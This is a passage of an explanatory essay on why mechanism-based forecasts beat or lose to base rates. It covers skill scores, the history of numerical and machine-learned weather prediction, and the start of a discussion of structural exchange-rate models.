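# Why Some Forecasts Based on Mechanisms Succeeded and Others Failed

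## What a mechanism-based forecast is and how to judge whether it succeeded

A mechanism-based forecast is a prediction that follows from a causal account of how a system works. A meteorologist makes one by computing tomorrow's temperature from the physics of the air, and a builder makes one by adding up the days that the foundations, walls and roof will take. The main alternative is to ignore the mechanism and count how often the outcome occurred in a chosen set of past cases. That frequency is the base rate, and the set of cases is the reference class.

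Both methods have well-known successes. Physics-based weather forecasts are more accurate than the seasonal average. But economists' models of exchange rates were less accurate than simply assuming that rates would not change, and the mass famines that some writers in the 1960s predicted from population growth and food supply did not occur when expected. Explaining these different results requires some agreement on what counts as a success, which is not simple to define.

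### A textbook that took eight years

The standard everyday example comes from *Beware the ‘inside view’*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s, a team in Israel was writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and none exceeded two and a half. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on, and the book took eight years.

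The two-year figure was a small mechanism-based forecast. The team extrapolated from the number of chapters the book needed and roughly how long the first two had taken. Fox's 40 percent was a base rate, and the curriculum teams Fox could remember were the reference class. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called these approaches the inside view (predicting from the details of the case) and the outside view (predicting from the record of similar cases). A mechanism-based forecast is an inside view whose causal steps someone can write down and check. Other inside views, such as an editor's hunch that a manuscript will sell, don't need a worked-out mechanism.

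The extrapolation failed partly because the first chapters were easier than the later ones. Divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies also caused delays, and nobody could have listed these in advance. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains that a delay can be likely even when each possible mishap is unlikely, because there are many of them. A building, for example, opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. With ten independent mishaps at 10 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A planner who pictures each step going well overlooks this risk, while the completion times of past buildings already include the delays these mishaps caused.

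### A difference of degree

Fox had to make a causal judgment to choose other curriculum teams as the comparison, rather than all books: whatever delayed those teams would probably delay this one. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* quotes the logician John Venn, who observed that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but leaves fewer cases to count. Beck gives the example of forecasting inflation early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Annual inflation had passed 5 percent in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so the base rate was anywhere from zero to about 20 percent, depending on the window.

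Forecasts based on mechanisms also depend on records of the past. An engineer who calculates how a new bridge will behave assumes that each part will behave as such parts have before. A character makes this point in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's usual opponent on these questions, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that inside and outside views form a continuum. Hanson described outside views as using categories close to the surface of things, and inside views as using more internal categories and longer chains of inference.

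Kahneman and Tversky had already put a number on the degree. Their procedure starts from the class average and moves toward the expert's own estimate only as far as the expert's record justifies:

estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions of this kind and the outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. She thinks she could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. The formula gives the base rate when ρ is zero and the uncorrected inside view when ρ is one.

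If the class average for the textbook is 8.5 years, the midpoint of Fox's range, and ρ is 0.3 (a made-up figure), the team's estimate of two years becomes about six and a half. This calculation leaves out the 40 percent chance that the book would never be finished. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. The result depends heavily on ρ, which forecasters often have to guess. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was, pushes that guess upward.

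### Measuring skill

A forecast can be accurate and still worthless: anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January. Forecasters therefore compare their errors with those of a benchmark forecast, the simple prediction that a forecast must beat to count as useful. Meteorologists commonly use climatology, the long-run average for the place and season. Economists often use the no-change forecast, which predicts that the latest value will persist. Skill is the reduction in error relative to the benchmark:

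skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the benchmark)

The mean squared error is the average of the squared misses. If a temperature forecast typically misses by 2 degrees and the benchmark, the seasonal average, typically misses by 4, the squares are 4 and 16, and the forecast's skill is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that matches the benchmark has a skill of 0. A forecast that typically missed by 5 degrees would have a skill of 1 − 25/16, or about −0.56, and its users would do better with the seasonal average.

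A forecast's skill score depends as much on the benchmark as on the forecast. Against a more accurate benchmark that typically misses by 2.5 degrees, the same 2-degree forecast has a skill of only 0.36. A claim that a model "beat the base rate" therefore means little unless we know which base rate was used. Because a modeller can tune a model until it fits the past, a forecast should be judged out of sample, on data that nobody used to build or tune the model.

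The formula gives a silly answer for the textbook. The team missed by 6 years and the 8.5-year benchmark missed by half a year, so the team's skill was 1 − 36/0.25 = −143. Had the book taken seven years instead of eight, the figure would have been about −10. Skill has to be measured over a run of forecasts, because a single case provides very little evidence of it. Kahneman likewise concedes that the outside view's accuracy in this instance was "surely a fluke" and should not count as evidence for the method. Fox's record did show, however, that two years was far outside the right range.

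### Direction, size, date and form

Many famous forecasts aren't a series of numbers, and calling them right or wrong throws away most of the information. A forecast can succeed or fail separately on four things: the direction of a change, its size, its date, and its form. The textbook team had the direction right, since a finished book did appear, but had the date wrong by six years. It also had the form wrong, because the ministry's enthusiasm had faded by then and no school ever used the book. A forecast can be roughly right about size, which here means the amount of work, and still be wrong about the date. Kahneman mentions long stretches in which little or nothing got written, and such stretches delay the finish without adding much work.

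How much each part of a forecast matters depends on the decision. A publisher who had booked a printer for year two needed the date, while a ministry deciding whether to fund the project needed the form. Defenders of a forecast tend to point to the part that came true and critics to the part that didn't, so it helps to settle which part people were relying on before judging the forecast.

How to judge a forecast also depends on whether it was conditional. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if its inputs take stated values. "If every chapter goes like the first two, the draft will take two years" is conditional, and it may well have been correct. "The draft will take two years" is unconditional, and to make it honestly the team would have had to judge how likely the condition was. The fair test of a conditional forecast is to put in the inputs that actually occurred and see whether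 the predicted result follows. If that isn't possible and the condition never held, the forecast is untested.

Forecasters often confuse conditional and unconditional forecasts without noticing. Kahneman and Tversky called this "conditionality". For example, an expert estimating a firm's revenue assumes normal conditions, doesn't mention war or depression, and then gives a range that is too narrow. A condition limits what the forecaster claimed only if it was stated in advance, and adding one after a miss is making an excuse.

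### Two hard cases

Suppose one member of the textbook team had guessed eight years because she expected the ministry to demand endless rewrites, but the ministry demanded none, and illness and divorce used up the time. By the definitions above, she forecast the date successfully, but because her mechanism was false, that success gives no reason to trust her next forecast. Nobody could detect the false mechanism from the date alone, but a causal account usually implies more than a final date. Hers implied a pile of rejected drafts by the end of the second year, and anyone could have looked for it. We have reason to trust a mechanism when its intermediate steps come true, or when it works on other cases.

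The other hard case is a well-reasoned warning that gives an event a 10 percent chance, after which the event does not happen. This doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, because they expected this outcome nine times in ten. Similarly, Fox's figures implied a 40 percent chance that the team would never finish, and Fox was not mistaken when it did. But the outcome doesn't vindicate the warning either, and a single outcome can favour the worse forecaster. If probabilities are scored by squared error, with an event counted as 1 and a non-event as 0, then after a non-event a forecast of 10 percent has an error of 0.01 and a forecast of "impossible" has an error of zero. Across 100 such warnings, ten of which come true, the 10 percent forecaster does slightly better, with an average error of 0.09 against 0.10.

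Checks of this kind do find faults. When people give ranges that they are 98 percent sure contain the true value, about 2 percent of the ranges should miss. Kahneman and Tversky reported that such ranges typically missed more than 25 percent of the time. Weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature missed about as often as they should, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and prompt feedback. Forecasters of a one-off danger have neither. The nearest substitute for such a check is to pool the warning with other 10 percent forecasts by the same person or method, which again requires choosing a reference class.

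### When to trust a mechanism

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people neglect the statistics of the past because they treat their problems as unique. They thought it obvious that the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases, is far more likely to produce a realistic figure when both views are applied with equal skill. Hanson (2005) applied the argument to technology in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation might come about instead of checking how long similar ones took.

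Decent evidence supports this position. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people who first planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the extra detail had made the forecast worse. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) reported that rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast, and that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that errors caused by poor data and models would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved.

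People have done all of these tasks many times, under much the same causes each time. *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) accepted the outside view for such tasks but not beyond them. Where engineers know every part precisely, they can compute an outcome that nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket. Where the causes behind past results have changed, those results are no longer a guide, and people end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. Forecasters can then still use a "weak inside view", in which they picture the causal process and draw only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where one side has much more support than the other.

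Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the decades-long growth in computing power. Engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. Yudkowsky argued that progress should speed up if minds a million times faster took over the work. He gave no rate and no guarantee that the curve would stay exponential, so his argument supplied little more than the direction, one of the four parts of a forecast.

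One worry is that everyone believes their own case is new. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character Plato, who defends the outside view, objects that software managers will then compare their projects only with projects that finished on time. Plato adds that we trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have succeeded before, so we are still relying on the outside view. Hanson, quoted in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), argues that inventing mechanisms is far too easy and that people should test them on familiar questions before applying them to remote ones.

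Hanson based his forecast for machine intelligence on about four past jumps in growth, among them farming and industry. Yudkowsky would have compared the same event to the origin of life, and another critic classed it with failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky countered by calling this exchange "reference class tennis". He had told Hanson in 2005 that a real outside view is available when one can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing. Hanson did not trust the record blindly, since he put the chance that the growth pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

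The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977 that some questions, such as the date of a cure for leukemia, have little or no relevant record, and Flyvbjerg conceded that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. *Model Combination and Adjustment* proposes a compromise in which forecasters combine several reference classes, then adjust the result with an inside view where they know something specific. The two sides still disagree about how to tell, before the outcome, that the causes have changed enough to set the record aside. Beck advises departing from the base rate when underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and admits to having stuck too closely to it when forecasting pandemic inflation.

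The natural evidence would be past cases in which a trend pointed one way and reasoning about changed causes pointed the other. Yudkowsky wondered in 2008 which had usually been right, but could not think of such a case.

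## Weather forecasts and how far ahead physics beats the seasonal average

Weather forecasting is the best-documented case of a mechanism-based forecast beating its benchmark, which here is the seasonal average. Physicists knew the relevant laws by about 1890, and forecasting centres now compare their predictions with the actual weather every day. These comparisons show how many days ahead the forecasts beat the average, and give a fairly good idea of why they stop doing so after that.

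A century ago, forecasters used a form of the outside view. Lynch's *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling* describes an index at Britain's Meteorological Office that sorted old weather maps into categories. A forecaster found past days that resembled today and checked what weather had followed. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who joined the Office in 1913, doubted that this could work well. He observed that astronomers don't predict the positions of the planets by searching for past nights with the same arrangement, because no arrangement ever occurs twice. He saw no reason to expect a catalogue to contain an exact match for today's weather map either.

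The Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes had set out the alternative in 1904. Forecasters would first determine the present state of the atmosphere from observations, then use the laws of physics to calculate how it would change. Bjerknes listed seven quantities to track (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and three components of wind) and seven equations linking them, but he could not solve the equations numerically.

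### How a numerical forecast works

Modern forecasters follow Bjerknes's plan, using a method called numerical weather prediction. They start with observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations, which cover some regions densely and others hardly at all. To estimate the state of the whole atmosphere, including places without measurements, they take the previous forecast's prediction for the present as a first guess and correct it toward the new observations. The size of the correction depends on how accurate the forecast and the observations usually are.

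Suppose the first guess for the temperature at one location is 10 degrees, with a typical error of 1 degree, and an instrument there reads 12, with a typical error of 2. Weighting each value by one over its squared error gives (10 × 1 + 12 × ¼) ÷ 1¼ = 10.4 degrees. The real calculation covers the whole globe at once and searches for a starting state that fits several hours of observations and also satisfies the equations of motion.

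Next, a computer calculates how this state will change. The equations describe how forces move the air, how mass and energy are conserved, and how pressure, density and temperature depend on one another. Nobody can solve them exactly, so modellers divide the atmosphere into boxes and advance the solution in short time steps. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet report in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that by 2015 forecasting centres were solving the equations at about half a billion points per step. Clouds and turbulent eddies are often smaller than a box, so modellers represent their average effect with approximate formulas. Even a physics-based forecast therefore relies a good deal on formulas that nobody derived from first principles, and Bauer and colleagues consider them fundamental to its skill.

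Forecasters then repeat the calculation, typically about 50 times, from slightly different starting states and often with small changes to the approximate formulas. This set of runs is called an ensemble. If a town gets rain in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 70 percent. If the runs diverge widely, users know not to rely on any one of them.

The last step is to check the forecasts. Centres score them every day, worldwide, so they quickly find out whether a change to the model helped. Because the forecast has a mechanism, they can also trace an error to its source. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for February 2014 that misplaced a large atmospheric wave over Europe. They traced the wave back to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast and held that region close to its true state, the error over Europe fell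 by about half.

### Richardson's failure and the forecasts of 1950

Richardson tried to carry out Bjerknes's plan by hand and published the result in 1922. He calculated that the surface pressure at a point in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal atmospheric pressure, but the measured pressure there had barely changed.

Richardson's forecast failed because of errors in his starting data. In the real atmosphere, winds and pressure differences are nearly in balance, so pressure changes slowly. The errors upset that balance, and the equations produced large, fast waves that did not exist in the real air. Lynch repeated the calculation on a computer and again got a change of 145 hectopascals. After he filtered the starting data to restore the balance, the change was less than 1 hectopascal. A popular explanation is that Richardson's time step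 was too long, which makes errors multiply from one step to the next, but as American Scientist points out, this cannot be the cause because he took only one step.

Richardson had called his result "a fairly correct deduction from a somewhat unnatural initial distribution", and Lynch's rerun supports him, since sensible inputs produced a sensible answer. The result was sound as a conditional forecast but useless as an unconditional one. His contemporaries saw a single forecast that was badly wrong and a method that needed an impossible amount of arithmetic, and few of them pursued it.

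A team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first computer forecasts in 1950. Five of them worked day and night for 33 days with ENIAC, an early electronic computer in Maryland, and produced four 24-hour forecasts. Each took about 24 hours to compute, just fast enough to keep pace with the weather. The team judged the results by eye. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, recreated the forecasts from a later reconstruction of the weather on those days and scored them against a no-change forecast. The table shows the errors he found in the forecast height of a pressure surface about five kilometres up, and the skill calculated from them. The last column scores errors in the slope of that surface, which drives the wind, and lower scores are better.

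| Forecast | Typical error in metres (no-change forecast) | Skill | Slope score (no-change forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 (95) | −0.41 | 61 (62) |
| 2 | 99 (115) | 0.26 | 46 (63) |
| 3 | 93 (89) | −0.09 | 46 (58) |
| 4 | 82 (81) | −0.02 | 39 (50) |

The famous first computer weather forecasts had larger squared errors than a forecast of "no change" in three of four cases. They predicted the slopes of the pressure surface better in all four, clearly in three and narrowly in the other. The forecasts put the whole surface too high or too low, which inflates the squared error but does little harm to a prediction of the wind, because wind depends on the slope. Meteorologists at the time were impressed anyway, and computer forecasts came into routine use within about five years.

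Since 1922, weather balloons with radio transmitters had begun measuring the upper air, mathematicians had worked out how short a time step had to be, and electronic computers had been built. The change most relevant to Richardson's error was that Charney had simplified the equations to remove the fast waves. The version that ran on ENIAC treated the atmosphere as a single layer in which each parcel of air keeps its total spin, including the spin it gets from the Earth's rotation. It needed only a map of pressure heights to start from, without separate wind measurements of the kind that had ruined Richardson's calculation.

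Charney's equation described much less of the atmosphere than Richardson's did, but it forecast better because people could measure its inputs. A few years later, weather services tried more realistic models with several layers. These performed poorly at first, so the services went back to single-layer models, which remained useful for almost a decade.

### Why skill runs out

Even with good data, small errors in the starting state grow. Suppose the error doubles every two days and starts at 1/64 of its maximum, where the maximum is the error of someone who picks a realistic weather map at random. It takes six doublings to get from 1/64 to 1, so skill lasts about 12 days. Halving the starting error adds one more doubling, which is only two more days. In general:

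horizon = doubling time × log₂(maximum error ÷ starting error)

Cutting the starting error to about a thousandth of its present size would extend the forecast by only 20 days, the time the error takes to double ten times. Further cuts would extend it more, with no upper limit.

Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded chaos theory, concluded in *Climatic Predictability* (1975) that the real atmosphere limits day-to-day weather forecasts to a few weeks at most. He reported that errors in large weather systems doubled every two to four days in most models. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster, reach their maximum within a fraction of a day, and then disturb the larger systems around them. Even if observers mapped every large system perfectly, after a day or so the forecast would be off by about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind.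 Those errors would then double every three days, as if they had been there from the start.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, puts the argument as a sum. Imagine a model that gives good forecasts for seven days, and halve the size of its boxes so that it captures smaller features. If errors in those smaller features double twice as fast, the finer detail adds only half as much time as before, or 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

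7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the forecast range, from seven days to 14. The seven days and the factor of one half are illustrative, and the total depends heavily on the factor. If each refinement added 0.8 times as much as the one before, the total would be 7 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 35 days. The case for some limit is therefore stronger than the case for any particular number of days, but it is not a mathematical proof. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the equations of fluid flow.

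The familiar two-week limit originally rested on fairly little evidence. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and others, who extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates cited in the paper are a little longer. In one, cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In high-resolution experiments that assume a perfect model, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

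The limit also depends on what is being forecast. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for global circulation anomalies. Longer forecasts are possible partly because the ocean changes slowly. If a warm patch of sea persists for months and makes some kinds of weather more likely, forecasters can predict a shift in the average without predicting the weather on any single day. This lets them forecast the warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific known as El Niño three to four months ahead. Multi-decade warming projections also concern averages rather than day-to-day weather, so Lorenz's limit on daily forecasts doesn't rule them out.

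### The measured record

Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of range per decade over 40 years, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. By the formula above, if errors double every two days, each extra day requires reducing the remaining starting error by about 29 percent. Part of the gain also came from better models. Satellites greatly improved estimates of the starting state. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has far more ocean, used to be much worse than those for the north but had nearly caught up by about 2000. Some individual forecasts succeeded further ahead, as when forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's unusual path eight days ahead in 2012.

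Meteorologists often measure accuracy by the correlation between the forecast departures from the seasonal average and the actual ones, and they call a forecast useful if this correlation, r, is above 0.6. It converts easily into skill against climatology, the seasonal-average benchmark. If a single forecast has no overall bias and its departures are as large as real ones, then:

skill = 2r − 1

A correlation of 0.6 gives a skill of 0.2. At 0.5 the forecast only matches climatology, and at zero the skill is −1. A single run of a good model is therefore much worse than climatology once it passes its horizon. It still predicts storms and heatwaves of realistic strength, but on the wrong days, so each mistimed event adds error both on the day it was predicted and on the day it happened.

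Forecasters can avoid doing worse than the seasonal average by shrinking the forecast toward it as accuracy falls. Multiplying the forecast's departures from the average by r, their correlation with the observed departures, gives a skill of r², which is never negative. At a correlation of 0.3, the raw forecast has a skill of −0.4 and the shrunken one has a skill of 0.09. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the same correction for human experts, but meteorologists have enough past forecasts to calculate the correlation instead of guessing it. Averaging an ensemble of runs does much of the shrinking automatically, because departures in opposite directions cancel out.

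Ensembles therefore beat climatology for longer than single forecasts do. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate of about 23 days. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, compared several ensembles out to 40 days. At 40 days, the one built by their company, Salient, still beat climatology on extreme values, though only slightly, because skill fades smoothly toward zero. It outscored the American and European physics-based ensembles throughout. These results don't conflict with the 23-day estimate, which covers different quantities.

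An ensemble's skill can also fall below zero. Bauer and colleagues note that a model's systematic biases matter more as the range increases. Once the runs contain no information about the particular day, any bias makes the forecast worse than the seasonal average. If an ensemble average runs too warm by half the normal day-to-day variation, its skill falls to about −0.25. Forecasters can remove much of this bias by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Some models also drift. GraphCast, which learned to forecast from past weather, produces too much variation after 25 to 30 days, and in Vonich and Hakim's runs its errors were still rising slowly after day 35.

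### Skill beyond 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They took a forecast for dates that had already passed, measured its errors against the actual weather, and worked backwards through the model to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced those errors. They made the changes and repeated the procedure many times for each of 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020.

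At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less squared error on average, and at least 77 percent less in every case. Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days for a smaller set of 61 forecasts. These forecasts kept a useful correlation with the real weather for 27.5 days and a statistically detectable one for 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the starting states were adjusted using the known outcome. To check whether the procedure had found the true state of the atmosphere or only a state that offset GraphCast's errors, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. At four days, the adjustments cut squared error by 62 percent in GraphCast but by only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data, but a large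 part of the gain still looks specific to GraphCast.

There is evidence that some of the benefit is real. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting state. On average they strengthened the tropical circulation, and balloon measurements suggest that the data Vonich and Hakim started from understate part of that circulation. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced errors by only 1 to 2 percent, so nearly all of the benefit came from corrections specific to each day.

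It is harder to say whether this refutes Lorenz. Vonich and Hakim argue that forecasts of the real atmosphere could not stay accurate for 30 days if small-scale errors quickly spoiled the large scales, so the connection between the two may be weak. But GraphCast's boxes in this experiment were about 100 kilometres wide, and the model contains no small scales from which errors could spread. Palmer describes a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig shrank the starting errors to a thousandth of their usual size. The small-scale errors quickly grew back in physics-based models, as Lorenz expected, but not in Pangu-Weather. A model without the process that is supposed to impose the limit provides little evidence about whether forecasters will run into it. The GraphCast experiment does show that the model can follow a path that stays close to the real weather for a month, but finding that path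 in advance might require observations far more precise than anyone can make.

### Models that learn from past weather

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather contain none of Bjerknes's equations. Their developers trained them on several decades of reconstructed weather to predict the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state. To forecast ten days, each model repeatedly applies the rule it has learned to its own output. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, that such models now rival physics-based ones at ranges from hours to about a month, with a fraction of the computation.

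*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two machine-learning ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It tested forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, using a score that measures the error of a whole probability forecast. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had 25 percent less error than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen had 17 percent less. Statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's error by 14 percent.

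These models rely only on records of past weather, as a forecast from the outside view would, but they use those records differently from the old index of maps. The index needed a past day that resembled today as a whole, and Richardson was right that good matches are rare. A learned model picks up how each pattern tends to change over a few hours, then chains those changes into sequences that may never have occurred before. In that respect it works more like a set of equations than like a base rate.

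It is less clear whether the learned rule amounts to a causal account, because nobody can read it and check it line by line. People can only test how the model behaves, and the results are mixed. The adjustments that Vonich and Hakim extracted from GraphCast made physical sense, but the lack of small-scale error growth in Pangu-Weather does not. Palmer suggests that Pangu-Weather lacks this growth because errors at the smallest scales are already about as large as they can get in the training data, which therefore contain no examples of them growing. A model can leave out a real part of the mechanism and still forecast better than its rivals, as Charney's single-layer model did.

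Weather models trained on data still depend on physical equations. Beucler and colleagues stress that the reconstructions of past weather used for training come from physics-based models combined with old observations. The starting state for each new forecast usually comes from a physics-based system as well. A few newer systems forecast directly from observations, but even these use observational products with physical modelling built in. Forecasters can therefore do without equations in the forecasting step itself, but nobody has yet shown that they could have done without them altogether.

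### Record heat and the choice of test

Physics-based models should have an advantage over learned models in forecasting unprecedented weather. The equations of motion hold at 45 degrees just as they do at 35, while a learned model has to extrapolate beyond its training data.

A global study by Zhang and colleagues, published in 2026, seemed to confirm this. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the study tested three learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind against the European Centre's single high-resolution forecast. The learned models predicted too few records, underestimated their size, and did worse the further a new record exceeded the old one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural difficulty with extrapolation.

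Several later studies dispute that conclusion, mainly because of how the test worked. Each learned model gave a single forecast, and its developers had trained it to minimise squared error or something close to it. A model does that best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 degrees, and the temperature has a one in ten chance of being 42 and will otherwise be 36. The average is 36.6, so the model never predicts a record, even if it has the probabilities exactly right. A single physics run gives one of the possible outcomes, which will sometimes be 42.

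Scoring only record-breaking days makes this worse. Suppose one forecaster predicts 36.6 degrees every day and an alarmist predicts 42. On the record days, the first forecaster is off by 5.4 degrees and the alarmist is exactly right. Over all days, the alarmist's mean squared error is 32.4, against 3.24 for the other. Scoring forecasts only on disasters rewards people for always predicting disaster, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

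Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, scored the same forecasts in several ways. The physics-based model tended to win when they scored only the records that occurred. The learned models generally won on scores that focus on extremes but also count false alarms. The learned models' errors were mostly missed records, while the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms. There is no neutral way to weigh the two errors. Scoring only the records that occurred leaves out false alarms, and one of the alternatives penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours cautious models.

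One way around the problem is to correct every model's forecasts statistically before comparing them, so that the test measures how much information they contain regardless of how cautious or extreme they are. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) did this for temperature, wind, pressure and rain. Learned models were the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking levels. However, the correction used the same data as the test, so the results show what the forecasts could achieve with ideal correction, not what users would have received.

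Comparing ensembles with ensembles is cleaner because both give probabilities. On this comparison, the results of October 2026 reverse the earlier conclusion, at least for heat. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45 percent of the record temperatures of 2022 were higher than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. Simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 percent, so much of the problem was that the runs were too cool and too similar, which is easy to fix. WeatherNext 2 still had the lower squared error for the probabilities of records three days ahead. Its error was 24 percent lower than that of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, while correction lowered the ensemble's error by 14 percent.

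On record days, the European Centre's high-resolution run was warmer than the average of the Centre's ensemble more than 80 percent of the time. A typical single run should be warmer than the average only about half the time. The difference doesn't quite fit the explanation given by Wessel and colleagues, who say the high-resolution run did well in earlier studies because it is a single run rather than an average. The run must either be warmer in general or contain some information that the ensemble average lacks.

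Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year, at ranges from two to ten days, and also examined the margin by which each record exceeded the old one. The learned ensembles beat the physics-based forecasts on heat and cold almost everywhere. For heat, their lead grew with the margin, whereas a failure to extrapolate would have shrunk it. For wind, their lead shrank at larger margins and longer ranges.

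Results also depend on the reference data. No one measures the weather at every point on the globe, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction of it, and there is more than one. When Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored some older single forecasts for 2020, switching the reconstruction reversed the ranking of the models. Learned models may also score better when the test uses the same reconstruction they trained on. The main result for heat still held with a different reconstruction.

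Any fault in the reconstruction also passes into the learned models. The reconstruction tends to make tropical cyclones too weak, and Beucler and colleagues report that learned models predict cyclone strength poorly even when they get the track roughly right. In their example, a 2023 typhoon, adding a small model trained on observed storms recovered much of the missing skill.

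## Why structural economic models lost to no-change forecasts

Richardson's weather forecast of 1922 failed because of bad starting data, and his equations gave a sensible answer once Lynch corrected the data. In the early 1980s, two economists similarly improved the inputs to exchange-rate models by using the interest rates and money supplies that later occurred instead of forecasts of them. The models still did no better than a no-change forecast. Bad input forecasts therefore can't explain the failure, and economists have argued for more than forty years about what does.

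### The monetary model

A structural model is one or more equations whose terms stand for causes. Economists choose the causes from theory, then estimate from past data how strongly each one acts. The best-known structural models of exchange rates treat an exchange rate as the price of one currency in terms of another, so it should depend on how much of each currency exists and how much of it people want to hold.

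Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three such models, all of them special cases of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m′) + a₂(y − y′) + a₃(r − r′) + a₄(π − π′) + a₅B + a₆B′ + u

The exchange rate, s, is the dollar price of a unit of foreign currency, so a rise in s means a weaker dollar. The other variables are the money supply (m), real income (y), the short-term interest rate (r), expected long-run inflation (π) and the accumulated trade balance (B). A prime marks the foreign country's value, and the same letter without a prime is the U.S. value. The exchange rate, money and income are in logarithms, so small differences in them are approximately percentage differences. Each a is a coefficient estimated from data, and u is the part of s that the equation doesn't explain.

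If the American money supply grows 10 percent more than the German one and nothing else changes, the dollar price of a mark should rise by about 10 percent, so a₁ should be 1. Higher American income makes people want to hold more dollars for spending, which strengthens the dollar, so a₂ should be negative.

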